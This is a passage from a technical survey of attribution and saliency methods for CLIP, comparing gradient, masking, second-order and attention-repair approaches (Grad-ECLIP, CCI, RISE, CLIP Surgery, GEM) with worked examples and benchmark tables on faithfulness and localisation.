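Another way to use derivatives is to ask how the score would change if one attention weight grew slightly. Chefer, Gur and Wolf built a method on this in 2021, which some papers call GAE and others GAME. It multiplies each attention weight by its derivative, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = \mathbf{1} + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{(l,h)}}\Big)\odot A^{(l,h)}$$

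Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The method then multiplies the matrices across layers, as rollout does. Unlike rollout, this map changes with the caption, but it contains only evidence in favour of the caption. A weight of 0.4 with a derivative of 0.05 contributes 0.02, while the same weight with a derivative of −0.05 contributes nothing, so a patch that counts against the caption looks the same as a patch that has no effect on the score. LeGrad (2024) also adapts gradient-based maps to transformers.

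Grad-ECLIP uses only the last attention layer. Its derivation treats the operations after attention as linear, so that the pooled embedding becomes a sum of contributions from all the layers. In the last one, the attention output for the class token is $\mathbf{o} = \sum_j a_j\mathbf{v}_j$, where $a_j$ are the attention weights and $\mathbf{v}_j$ the value vectors. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the derivative of the score with respect to $\mathbf{o}$, then $a_j\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)$ is roughly what patch $j$ contributes through this layer. Grad-ECLIP changes one factor:

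$$m_j = \lambda_j\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j), \qquad \lambda_j = \text{norm}\big(\cos(\mathbf{q}_{\text{cls}},\mathbf{k}_j)\big)$$

The "loosened" weight $\lambda_j$ is the min-max normalised cosine between the class token's query and the patch's key. Zhao and colleagues use it because the real attention weights are so sparse. For example, with one head and keys of equal length, three patches with attention weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 get loosened weights of 1, 0.49 and 0. The second patch therefore appears about half as important as the first, although its attention weight is only a tenth as large.

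Cui and Fan (2026), in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, show that the other factor, Grad-ECLIP's main ingredient, is the same attention gradient that Chefer and colleagues had already used. Because $\mathbf{o}$ is a weighted sum, the derivative of the score with respect to $a_j$ is exactly $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j$. They also object that Grad-ECLIP treats a layer with several heads as if it had one, so its map explains a modified model. Cui and Fan have competing methods, and write that reviewers kept asking them for comparisons with Grad-ECLIP. But their algebra is correct, and a small example shows that merging the heads can matter. Suppose one head attends fully to the bird's patch and reads a feature there worth +0.04 to the score, while a second head would read −0.04 from the same patch but doesn't attend to it. The patch contributes 0.04, but Grad-ECLIP gets zero because it adds the two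 values before weighting them.

### Removing regions

Masking methods change the input and run the model again. RISE, published in 2018, covers the image with a random pattern, records the score, and repeats this many times. With $N$ random masks $B_n$ that leave each region visible with probability $p$, the value of region $j$ is

$$r_j = \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{n=1}^{N}B_n(j)\;s(I\odot B_n,\,T)$$

This is approximately the average score over the masks in which region $j$ was visible. It therefore measures how well the model does when the region is visible and the rest of the image is randomly masked. RISE needs no access to the model's internals, but it is slow. *PhaseWin* (2026) lists it at 5,000 model runs per image.

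Concept Cluster Importance (CCI), from November 2025, needs far fewer. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, describe it as follows.

1. Group the patch tokens into $K$ clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts similar vectors together. Their illustration uses seven clusters.
2. Choose one cluster and set the attention scores towards its patches to minus infinity, in every layer and every head. After the softmax, these patches get a weight of exactly zero.
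3. Run the image encoder again and compute the new score $s_k$.
4. Record the fall, $\Delta s_k = s - s_k$.
5. When all clusters are done, divide each fall by the sum of all the falls, and give every patch in a cluster the resulting value.

With seven clusters, this takes eight runs of the image encoder, one of them without a mask. The formula stops every token, not just the class token, from attending to the masked patches, so their content can't reach the score through neighbouring patches. This is equivalent to running the transformer on the remaining patches alone. Other masking methods have to fill the gap with something, such as black, noise or blur, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that the explanation then depends on which fill is used.

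For example, a photograph might have a score of 0.30 and three clusters: 30 patches of bird, 100 patches of lake and 66 patches of sky. Without the bird the score falls to 0.28, without the lake it falls to 0.25, and without the sky it rises to 0.31. The falls are 0.02, 0.05 and −0.01, which add up to 0.06. The map divides each fall by this total, so it shows 0.33 on the bird, 0.83 on the lake and −0.17 on the sky. These values are a fair measure of how much the score would fall if the model had no access to one cluster and full access to the others, but they favour large clusters. Removing the bird lowers the score by 0.00067 per patch and removing the lake lowers it by 0.0005 per patch, yet the map gives the lake a higher value.

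Blocking a region can lower a caption's score without affecting the model's choice of caption. If blocking the lake lowered the scores of all the candidate captions by 0.05, CCI would report the same fall for the lake, but the ranking of the captions and their softmax shares would not change. Grad-CAM, gradient-weighted attention and the masking methods can all be applied to the difference between two captions' scores, which would measure a region's effect on the choice between them more directly.

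### Attributing the score to pairs of regions and words

The score compares an image embedding with a text embedding, so a region's importance depends on the caption. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, argue that methods that divide the score among regions alone, or among words alone, can't show which word a region was matched with. Their method assigns a number to each pair of an image feature and a text feature.

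Write the score as $f(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \mathbf{g}(\mathbf{a})\cdot\mathbf{h}(\mathbf{b})$, with an image encoder $\mathbf{g}$ and a text encoder $\mathbf{h}$. The method also needs two uninformative inputs for comparison, a black image $\mathbf{r}_a$ and a text of padding tokens $\mathbf{r}_b$. The derivation begins with a quantity that can be written as

$$\big(\mathbf{g}(\mathbf{a})-\mathbf{g}(\mathbf{r}_a)\big)\cdot\big(\mathbf{h}(\mathbf{b})-\mathbf{h}(\mathbf{r}_b)\big)$$

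Multiplied out, this is the score of the real pair, minus the scores of the black image with the caption and of the photograph with the padding, plus the score of the two empty inputs together. It measures what the photograph and the caption produce together, beyond what either produces with an empty partner. It also equals a double integral of the second derivative of $f$, taken from the black image to the photograph and from the padding to the caption. Since neither encoder sees the other's input, the double integral splits into a product of two separate ones. The result is a table with one entry per pair of features:

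$$A_{ij} = \sum_k (\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{r}_a)_i\;J^a_{ki}\;J^b_{kj}\;(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{r}_b)_j, \qquad J^a_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_i}\big(\mathbf{r}_a+\alpha(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{r}_a)\big)\,d\alpha$$

$J^a$ holds the derivatives of the image embedding, averaged along a straight line from the black image to the photograph, and $J^b$ is its counterpart for text. Moeller and colleagues approximate each average with 50 steps. Summing the entries for each pair of patch and word gives a table of patches against words.

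These entries add up to a quantity the model computes, unlike the entries of CLIP's token-wise similarity table. That quantity is the one at the start of the derivation, and the sum matches it apart from the numerical error of the 50 steps. If both encoders were linear and the comparison inputs were zero, an entry would be the product of one patch's contribution to the image embedding and one word's contribution to the text embedding. The integrals extend this idea to nonlinear encoders.

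Moeller and colleagues then treat the total as an approximation of the score, which holds only if pairs containing the black image or the padding text score close to zero. Suppose the real pair scores 0.30, the black image with the caption 0.18, the photograph with the padding 0.15, and the two empty inputs together 0.12. The table would then add up to 0.09, and it would account for that part correctly but leave out most of the score. The choice of a black image also matters, as fill colour does in masking, because a dark region of a photograph hardly differs from it.

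Moeller and colleagues attribute the image-text score to the second-last hidden layer because attributing it to pixels would take a great deal of computation. They acknowledge that tokens at this depth are no longer strictly tied to the input at their position, and they advise against reading the values as guaranteed explanations. They use the method mainly to study how well words and objects match, and the results vary widely between object classes.

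### What deletion and insertion measure

A deletion test checks whether a map is faithful, meaning that it marks what the model relies on. The tester removes pixels in order from hottest to coldest and measures how fast the model's performance falls. If the map is faithful, performance should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the hottest pixels first, so performance should rise quickly if the map is faithful.

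Agarwal and colleagues replaced about 0.5 per cent of the pixels with random noise at each of 100 steps, which destroyed about half of the image by the end. At each step they recorded the share of ImageNet photographs that CLIP ViT-B/16 still classified correctly. The area under this curve is approximately the average accuracy over the steps, so a lower value is better for deletion and a higher value for insertion. The figures below are for top-1 accuracy, with maps drawn for the correct label. The last column is a deletion test on captioned photographs from COCO, in which the model had to find the right image for a caption.

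| Method | ImageNet deletion (lower is better) | ImageNet insertion (higher is better) | COCO deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | 0.195 |
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | 0.171 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | 0.172 |
| GAME | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.171 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.179 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ECLIP without $\lambda_j$ | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.139 |
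| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.125 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 | 0.065 |

The developers of CCI made this comparison themselves. They name RISE as a baseline, but their tables have no row for it. They also give no figure for a random order of pixels, so the table doesn't show how much better than chance the weaker methods are.

The methods rank mostly as expected from their formulas, with those that ignore the text at the bottom. Rollout did worse on deletion than raw attention, which it was meant to improve. The loosened weights that Cui and Fan object to make little difference here: Grad-ECLIP scores 0.246 with them and 0.254 without. Nearly all of Grad-ECLIP's advantage over Grad-CAM comes from the factor $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j$, which is the attention gradient.

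MaskCLIP's ranking is more surprising, because it is a similarity map and uses no derivative. It passes the value vectors of the last attention layer through the later linear layers and compares them with the text embedding. Unlike the final patch tokens, these value vectors contribute to the class token. If the remaining operations were linear, MaskCLIP's similarities would nearly equal $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j$, which probably explains why it did better than several methods that start from the score. CLIP Surgery, which alters the model's attention before drawing its map, came close to Grad-ECLIP on insertion but not on deletion.

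CCI beats Grad-ECLIP by much more on deletion (27 per cent lower) than on insertion (9 per cent higher). This may be partly because CCI marks whole clusters, so the noise soon covers complete objects, while a speckled map leaves an object visible through the gaps. Averaging Grad-ECLIP's values within CCI's clusters and repeating the test would separate the benefit of the clusters from the benefit of measuring the fall in the score.

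Moeller and colleagues ran a similar test on COCO, removing patches while leaving the caption unchanged, but they tracked the score instead of the accuracy and did include a random order. For the original CLIP model, the area under the deletion curve was 16.3 with second-order attribution, 20.5 with a random order and 24.0 with the token-wise similarities of the final tokens. Removing the patches with the highest similarities first therefore lowered the score less than removing patches at random. The insertion test, where higher is better, gave a consistent result, with 16.2 for the similarities and 20.5 for the random order. This fits the earlier finding that CLIP's raw similarity maps are often reversed, since following a reversed map would remove the background first.

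The same similarities ranked words usefully, but not patches. When Moeller and colleagues removed words instead of patches, the area was 1.15 in the order given by the similarities and 1.31 in a random order. The poor ranking of patches is a reason to be cautious about treating token-wise heatmaps as explanations of CLIP's score.

### Removed pixels and duplicated evidence

Hooker and colleagues objected in 2019 that deletion produces images unlike anything in the training data. Accuracy may fall because the model has lost evidence it needs, or only because the altered image is unfamiliar. The tests described here also differ in how they replace deleted pixels. Agarwal and colleagues use random noise, while *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a version that blurs the pixels. Blur keeps the colours of a lake, so a model that recognises water by its colour would lose less accuracy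 with blur than with noise.

Deleting regions in random order is a partial control, because it damages the image by the same amount. If deleting them in the map's order lowers the score faster, the amount of damage does not explain the extra fall. But random deletion scatters the noise across the image, while an object-shaped map concentrates it, so the two images are not equally unusual even when the amount of damage is the same.

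CCI avoids the problem when it makes its map, because it removes patches by blocking attention instead of painting over pixels. Agarwal and colleagues say that this preserves the input distribution. That seems too strong, because CLIP is normally trained with all the patches of an image present. The test they use to rank CCI also does paint over pixels, with the same noise that they criticise in other methods. A test that blocked attention instead would be consistent with their argument, but it would resemble CCI's own procedure even more closely.

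Moeller and colleagues answer the objection by replacing an object in the caption with a different but plausible one, because it is easier to write a natural caption with one wrong word than to make a natural photograph with one missing object. In 100 COCO pairs that they annotated by hand, the score and the attribution between the word and the object's box each fell in 95.2 per cent of cases. In a larger set made from templates, the score fell in 89.1 per cent of pairs and the attribution in 74.1 per cent. So in at least 15 per cent of the template pairs, the score fell although the attribution to the object's box didn't. The drop in those pairs must have come from other regions, other words, or the part of the score that the table leaves out. This check uses ordinary inputs, but it tests only whether the attribution responds to the word, not whether the marked pixels are the ones that matter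 to the score.

Duplicated evidence causes a different kind of error. Suppose the lake photograph contains two birds, and the score is 0.30 if at least one is visible and 0.20 if neither is. Blocking only one bird doesn't change the score. CCI would therefore give both birds a value of zero if they fell into separate clusters, but would measure a fall of 0.10 if they shared one. Clustering helps when the copies look alike, but not when the same information comes from things that look different, such as a bird and the water it usually sits on. A derivative at the original image can also miss both birds, because a small change to one has no effect while the other is visible.

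RISE handles this case better because it hides many different combinations of regions. If each region is visible in half of the masks, the average score is 0.30 over the masks that show the first bird, and the same for the second. Over the masks that show an irrelevant patch of grass, the average is 0.275, because neither bird is visible in a quarter of them. Both birds therefore appear on the map, but the difference is small, so RISE needs many masks to measure it reliably.

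Insertion and deletion tests can also disagree when an image contains duplicate evidence, such as two birds. Inserting one bird is enough to bring the score to its maximum, but the score does not fall until both are deleted. A map that ranked one bird first and the other last would therefore do perfectly on insertion and badly on deletion. Neither result is wrong, because insertion tests whether regions are sufficient for a high score and deletion tests whether they are necessary.

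*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, which searches for a small set of regions that is sufficient on its own. The paper uses TRACE as the starting point for a greedy search, which ranks regions by adding the one that most raises the model's response at each step. On correctly classified ImageNet photographs and a convolutional CLIP model, this improved the insertion area from 0.668 to 0.685 but worsened the deletion area, which rose from 0.046 to 0.072. By default, the search considers only the model's response to the regions it keeps, so it does not favour placing a redundant region, such as a second bird, near the top.

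### When a method resembles its test

CCI measures what happens when regions disappear, and a deletion test also measures what happens when regions disappear. A method of this kind has an advantage over a method based on derivatives before anyone looks at a single image. Search methods go further, because they optimise nearly the same quantity that the test reports. The objective in *PhaseWin*, for example, is

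$$G(S) = s_{\text{ins}}(S) + \big(1 - s_{\text{del}}(S)\big)$$

where $s_{\text{ins}}(S)$ is the model's response when only the regions in $S$ are visible and $s_{\text{del}}(S)$ is the response when only those regions are missing. Gu and colleagues regard this as a strength, since faithfulness is a claim about what happens when the image changes, and it makes sense to search for regions by changing the image. That is a good reply if the test is the right definition of faithfulness. If the test rewards something else as well, such as noise that confuses the model in a particular way, then the search will find that too.

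Scoring the same maps with a different test is one way to look for such a problem. *PhaseWin* includes a comparison using CLIP ViT-L/14 on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The comparison divides each image into 50 irregular regions and tracks the probability of the class. It reports μ-fidelity alongside deletion and insertion. To calculate μ-fidelity, random sets of regions are removed, and the fall in the model's response is correlated with the total importance that the map gave to each removed set.

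| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | μ-fidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.501 | 0.421 | 0.189 |
| Plain gradient | 0.478 | 0.440 | 0.188 |
| RISE | 0.316 | 0.636 | 0.151 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.279 | 0.649 | 0.160 |
| Greedy search | 0.139 | 0.824 | 0.174 |

The two gradient methods in the first rows, which differentiate the response with respect to the pixels, are the worst on deletion and insertion and the best on μ-fidelity. RISE is the worst on μ-fidelity, even though both remove random regions. The tests evidently measure different things. Deletion uses only the order of the regions and depends heavily on the first few, while μ-fidelity uses the size of every value. All the μ-fidelity correlations are also low. A method can rank the most important regions first and still poorly predict the effect of removing an arbitrary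 part of the image.

These figures can't be compared with those for CCI, because the model, the regions and the tracked quantity differ, and *PhaseWin* doesn't include CCI. Grad-ECLIP does better on deletion than the plain gradient or Grad-CAM in both comparisons, so a second group's results give some support to its lead over other methods that don't remove parts of the image. The tables that support CCI's lead over Grad-ECLIP come from CCI's own developers, and greedy search has shown that a method that optimises removal can beat Grad-ECLIP on deletion by a wide margin.

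A better deletion result also doesn't prove that a map explains the score under test. *Disentangling Hallucinations* computes maps from a modified text embedding but classifies the partly deleted images with the original one. The gap between insertion and deletion grew by 2.01 for one attention-based method and by 1.12 for Grad-CAM. The new maps therefore ordered the pixels better for the original text, even though they explain the similarity to a slightly different one. The paper takes the gain as a sign that the maps agree better with the features the model uses. That may be true, but the test measures only how well a map orders the pixels, not whether the map was computed from the score under test.

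### Models with known reasoning and random weights

A stricter test would use a model whose reasoning is known in advance. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) built such a test with simple pictures of coloured shapes and questions such as how many red squares are left of the blue circle. They trained two copies of MDETR, a model that processes image and text together. The first copy's training set required it to use the shapes' positions, while the second copy could ignore them and get the right answer by counting all the red squares. The second copy answered every question correctly on its own kind of picture but only 49 per cent on the other kind, where extra red squares stood on the wrong side, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut.

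The explanation methods mostly failed to distinguish the two models. One method placed about 44 per cent of the heat on the relevant objects for both models. Another placed 61.6 per cent there for the model that used positions and 68.9 per cent for the model that used the shortcut, so its maps looked better for the model with the worse reasoning. MDETR isn't a contrastive model with separate encoders, and Belsare and colleagues didn't test Grad-ECLIP, CCI or second-order attribution. The design would also work for CLIP, though, for example with one copy trained on birds that always appear on water and another on birds with random backgrounds.

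An older and simpler check needs no special training data. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and drew the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network has learned, however well it outlines the object. It may only be picking up edges and contrasts in the photograph. Gu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that some visually appealing maps fail to reflect the model's parameters. The test can only rule maps out, because a map that changes completely when the weights do may still misrepresent what the trained model uses.

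The check is more informative for a model like CLIP because the weights of its two encoders can be randomised separately. Randomising the text encoder should destroy any link between a word and the region it names, but it would leave raw attention and rollout unchanged, because neither uses the text. Randomising the image encoder would need some care with CCI. Patches of water have similar colours, and even a network with random weights may give similar patches similar features, so k-means could still separate the bird from the lake. The map might then keep its outlines even though the values assigned to the clusters had become meaningless. A fair check would compare those values before and after randomisation, rather than how similar the two maps look.

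## How well maps match annotated objects

Localisation tests, which are more common than deletion tests, compare a map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. When researchers tested CLIP's plain patch-text similarity maps this way in 2022, the maps were on average brighter on the background than on the object. Later work found ways to correct this without retraining CLIP, which led to a dispute about whether the corrected maps still explain the model.

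### Overlap and score contrast

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU). It needs a yes-or-no answer for every pixel, so the tester chooses a threshold and marks all pixels above it. If $P$ is the set of marked pixels and $G$ the set of pixels inside the outline, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P\cap G|}{|P\cup G|}$$

The mean IoU, or mIoU, is the average over images and classes, and it depends heavily on the threshold. In *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) therefore tried thresholds in steps of 0.01 for each image and kept the best one. This treats all maps alike, but it can also inflate the score of a bad map, because a low enough threshold marks the whole image.

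The measure gives the same score to a map that has the object exactly backwards and a map with no information, as the earlier photograph with four patches shows. The normalised "dog" map had values of 1 on the head, 0.8 on the body, 0 on the grass and 0.2 on the sky. A threshold of 0.5 marks exactly the dog, so the IoU is 1. The reversed map has values of 0, 0.2, 1 and 0.8 on the same patches. Its best threshold marks all four patches, two of which are the dog, so the IoU is 0.5. A blank map that marks everything also gets 0.5.

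Li and colleagues therefore introduced a second measure, mean score contrast (mSC). For a normalised map $M$, it is

$$\text{mSC} = \underset{\text{classes}}{\text{mean}}\ \underset{\text{images}}{\text{mean}}\Big(\underset{\text{object}}{\text{mean}}\,M \;-\; \underset{\text{background}}{\text{mean}}\,M\Big)$$

In the example, the score contrast is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the correct map, −0.8 for the reversed map and 0 for the blank one. The contrast needs no threshold, but it doesn't measure whether the word fits the picture. After min-max normalisation, the map for the absent "cat" would also have a contrast of 0.8 on the dog's outline.

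### Maps that favour the background

Li and colleagues found negative score contrast for five versions of CLIP on three datasets. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, a 2023 paper from the same group, repeated the test with a fourth dataset. VOC 2012, ImageNet-S50 and COCO 2017 have outlines of objects, while Pascal Context also labels the surrounding scene. The table gives the results in per cent.

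| Image encoder | mSC, ImageNet-S50 | mSC, VOC 2012 | mSC, Pascal Context | mSC, COCO 2017 | mIoU, VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −26.50 | −27.88 | −14.02 | −19.17 | 17.78 |
| ResNet-101 | −23.30 | −23.48 | −9.90 | −17.31 | 18.06 |
| ViT-B/32 | −21.86 | −24.06 | −17.68 | −21.02 | 17.56 |
| ViT-B/16 | −18.84 | −19.86 | −16.73 | −23.37 | 17.36 |
| ViT-L/14 | −18.34 | −24.42 | −20.26 | −27.51 | 17.24 |

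All twenty contrasts are negative, which means the background is brighter than the object on average. For ViT-B/16 on VOC, the difference is about a fifth of the colour scale. In individual maps, the object may still be brighter. The prompt wording doesn't seem to cause the negative contrasts, because two papers with different prompts got similar results for ViT-B/16 on VOC. The contrast was −18.55 in the first paper, which used "a photo of the", and −19.86 in the second, which averaged 85 templates.

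The overlap figures hardly differ between encoders, ranging from 17.24 to 18.06 on VOC and from 27.87 to 28.18 on ImageNet-S50. Five different networks would be unlikely to score this similarly if the shapes of their maps affected the result. The threshold search probably defaulted to marking the whole image most of the time. If so, the VOC figure of 17.36 is close to the average share of the image that the object covers.

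Li and colleagues then inverted the maps with their method RCLIP, which replaces every value $M$ with $1-M$. This flips the sign of the score contrast and leaves its size unchanged. On VOC, the mIoU rose from 17.78 to 41.17 with ResNet-50. With ViT-B/16 it rose from 17.36 to 37.36, which is better than the 30.64 for gradient-weighted attention. The original maps must therefore have contained a good deal of information about where the object was, but with the wrong sign.

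This doesn't show grounding, because a reversed map could highlight whatever stands out in the image, regardless of the word. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Lexical Representation for Interpretable Visual-Language Alignment*, gave each patch the class name with the highest similarity and compared the result with the outlines in COCO 2017. CLIP reached an mIoU of 5.3, compared with 5.0 for random assignment. If patches on a dog had an especially low similarity to "dog" compared with other class names, they would be given the right name less often than chance. CLIP's near-chance score therefore suggests that most of the reversal is common to all words. The 2023 paper's observation that an empty string produces a similar map also suggests this.

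### Two explanations of the reversal

In the 2022 paper, Li and colleagues blamed the way CLIP pools its tokens. They froze CLIP's weights and trained only a new pair of linear projections on 3 million captioned images, using different ways of pooling the patch tokens. The score contrast was −13.86 with attention pooling, −4.11 with average pooling and 16.67 with max pooling, which takes the highest value of each channel over all patches. They argue that averaging lets an object's features drift to background positions, because moving them doesn't change the average. Max pooling ties each channel to the position where it is strongest.

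The 2023 paper instead attributes the problem to the attention layers, where patches on an object collect content from unrelated regions. To measure this, the researchers took the patch most similar to the class name and found that, in most images, only a small share of its last-layer attention fell on the object.

The experiments don't show which of the two explanations is right, because either of two changes is enough to correct the map. Max pooling changed the sign without altering the attention, and the repair described below changes it with the original pooling still in place.

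CLIP's architecture makes the second explanation plausible for the last layer, where the loss depends only on what the class token collects. The class token's query affects the score, but the patch tokens' queries don't, so the loss didn't reward a patch on the bird for attending to the rest of the bird. Training did push the content of the value vectors towards the captions, because the class token collects a weighted sum of them.

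### Replacing the attention

The repair in the 2023 paper is called CLIP Surgery. It uses CLIP's own weights and needs no training. The main step changes how patches choose what to attend to. Ordinary attention compares queries $Q$ with keys $K$, while the new version compares the value vectors $V$ with each other:

$$\text{softmax}(s\,QK^{\mathsf T})\,V \quad\longrightarrow\quad \text{softmax}(s\,VV^{\mathsf T})\,V$$

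Here $s$ is a scale factor. Suppose $s$ is 1, the dog's head and body patches both have the value vector (2, 0), and the grass and sky patches both have (0, 2). The dot product of the head patch's value vector is 4 with itself and with the body's, and 0 with the grass's and the sky's. After the softmax, the head patch's attention weights are about 0.49 for each dog patch and 0.01 for each background patch. Its output is (1.96, 0.04), which is close to its original value vector. With ordinary attention, the head patch's query might match the grass patch's key instead, and its output would then come mostly from the grass.

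The full procedure has further steps:

1. Run the image through CLIP as usual, and keep the input $x_i$ of every layer.
2. Start a second path at layer 7. Apply the new attention to $x_7$ and add the result to $x_7$.
3. At every later layer, apply the new attention to the original path's $x_i$ and add the result to the second path.
4. Leave out the feed-forward networks, the small networks that transform each token after attention, from the second path.
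5. Compare the patch tokens at the end of the second path with the class names.
6. For each patch, subtract a weighted average over all the class names, which removes what they have in common.

The second path is necessary because later layers need the kind of inputs they received in training. The stated reason for the fourth step is that the feed-forward networks' outputs point away from the matching text. The last network's output had a cosine of only 0.1231 with that text, further off than non-matching labels normally are. This is weak evidence by itself, since a layer can matter to the final result without its output resembling the text.

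The paper reports how much each change matters for ViT-B/16 on Pascal Context:

| Change | mSC |
|---|---|
| None | −16.73 |
| New attention in the last layer only | 29.13 |
| New attention in several layers, single path | −7.73 |
| New attention in several layers, second path | 32.30 |
| Second path with feed-forward networks only | −4.28 |
| Second path with attention only | 34.32 |

Changing one layer accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The patch tokens that enter the last layer must therefore already distinguish the object from the background, and the last layer's attention makes the map worse. The gain from this change may be slightly overstated. The final figure of 34.32 is for the complete method, including the subtraction in step 6, so the figure of 29.13 may include it too. In a separate test, the subtraction had an effect of about 3 points.

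With all the changes, ViT-B/16 reached an mIoU of 55.78 and a score contrast of 41.64 on VOC, well above the inverted map's scores. However, the subtraction makes the map for "dog" depend on which other classes are in the list.

### MaskCLIP and GEM

MaskCLIP makes a smaller change. It compares the last layer's value vectors with the text, skipping that layer's attention and feed-forward network, so the layer does not mix information between patches. Value-value attention starts from the same vectors but averages each one with the others that resemble it.

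In *Grounding Everything*, Bousselham, Petersen and colleagues (2023) found that comparing queries with queries, or keys with keys, worked slightly better than comparing values with values. Their method, GEM, normalises the vectors to equal length so that long ones don't dominate. It sets the sharpness of the softmax from the average length of the tokens, repeats the comparison once, and combines the results for queries, keys and values.

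They also explain why this kind of attention produces clean maps. A token that takes most of its content from similar tokens moves towards their average, so repeated steps gather the tokens into clusters. Clusters also formed in a simulation with 20 random vectors and a random projection. The operation therefore creates groups even in data that has none, so a smooth, complete area on a repaired map is partly due to the repair.

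Bousselham and colleagues compared the methods on semantic segmentation, where a method has to choose among all the class names in a dataset for each patch. This is harder than outlining a class that is known to be present. The figures are mIoU in per cent with CLIP ViT-B/16, and they aren't comparable with the 55.78 above.

| Method | VOC | Pascal Context | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 10.4 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
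| MaskCLIP | 28.6 | 23.8 | 10.2 |
| CLIP Surgery | 41.2 | 30.5 | 12.9 |
| GEM | 46.2 | 32.6 | 15.7 |

MaskCLIP's result matters most for interpretation because the method adds no grouping. It still nearly triples plain CLIP's score on VOC, so the last layer's value vectors must already match class names in roughly the right places. These vectors do more than mark whatever stands out, because the test requires the right name as well as the right place. CLIP Surgery and GEM score higher still, which could be due to better access to the same information or to smoothing.

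Bousselham and colleagues tested the methods on OpenImages V7, a dataset with almost 6,000 classes, by checking whether they correctly classified annotated points as inside or outside an object. GEM scored 50.9, CLIP Surgery 47.8, MaskCLIP 42.0 and plain CLIP 27.6. OVSeg, which was trained on segmentation masks, scored 22.5. Masks cover few kinds of objects, and Bousselham and colleagues think training on them narrowed OVSeg's vocabulary. If so, CLIP loses some of what it learned about location from captions when it is trained further on a smaller set of carefully labelled images.

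### Segmentation figures since 2025

These benchmark scores from 2022 and 2023 are now out of date, but the gap between plain and repaired maps remains. *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) gives plain CLIP an average mIoU of 11.6 per cent over eight benchmarks, compared with 39.1 for SCLIP and 39.4 for NACLIP, which also change the attention in the last layer.

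Plain CLIP scores 16.2 on VOC when the background counts as a class, but 41.8 when only the twenty object classes count. This gap helps to explain its failure, because token mixing would produce it. If every patch in a picture of a dog has absorbed the picture's subject, CLIP will label the background "dog" too. Only the first score counts that error.

The best recent averages without extra training are about 44 per cent. *Target Refocusing via Attention Redistribution for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports 44.2 with CLIP ViT-B/16 and no more computation than plain CLIP. *Looking Beyond the Window* (2026) reports 44.0, and its method improves three existing ones by 0.6 to 1.6 points. Gains of this size are hard to interpret because two papers' scores for the same method can differ by almost as much. For example, SCLIP averages 39.1 in the first paper and 38.2 in the second.

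A larger model doesn't necessarily produce better maps. With ViT-L/14, *Target Refocusing* reports an average of 29.5 for SCLIP and 36.4 for NACLIP, both lower than with the smaller ViT-B/16. GEM also scored lower with the larger model on VOC and Pascal Context. Researchers usually develop these repairs on the smaller model, so the repairs may suit it better. The lower scores therefore don't prove that the larger model encodes less information about location.

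*Plug-in Feedback Self-adaptive Attention in CLIP for Training-free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (2025) supports the diagnosis from 2023. It adds a correction to several kinds of attention, and ordinary query-key attention gained the most, at 2.9 to 4.6 points. The paper attributes the larger gain to query-key attention's poorer match between patches and text.

### Whether a repaired map explains CLIP

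CLIP Surgery is presented as an explanation of the original model because all its parameters come from CLIP. Its developers argue that methods that add layers or fine-tune no longer explain CLIP. Their own 2022 method, which adds new projections, fails that standard. On this account, the information in the maps was already in CLIP's tokens, and CLIP Surgery makes it visible.

Zhao and colleagues, who developed Grad-ECLIP, object that changing the architecture makes the explanation less interpretable. They add that similarity maps only follow the computation forwards, so the highlighted features are "not necessarily used in the final prediction".

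A repaired map could mislead about the score because it leaves out the attention weights that determine how much each region counts. Suppose that, for the bird on the lake, the value vectors on the bird have a match of 0.30 with "bird" and those on the lake 0.10. The repaired map will highlight the bird. But if a tenth of the class token's attention goes to the bird and the rest to the lake, the bird contributes 0.03 to the score through that layer and the lake contributes 0.09.

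Zhao and colleagues also tested localisation on ImageNet-S, which has object outlines for 12,419 images. The point game measures how often the brightest spot on a map lies on the object. The energy measure is the share of the map's total brightness that lies on the object, and mask IoU measures the overlap between the map and the object.

| Method | Point game | Energy on object | Mask IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
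| Grad-CAM | 0.185 | 0.315 | 0.125 |
| GAME | 0.471 | 0.444 | 0.089 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.404 | 0.141 | 0.248 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.576 | 0.398 | 0.347 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.890 | 0.600 | 0.287 |

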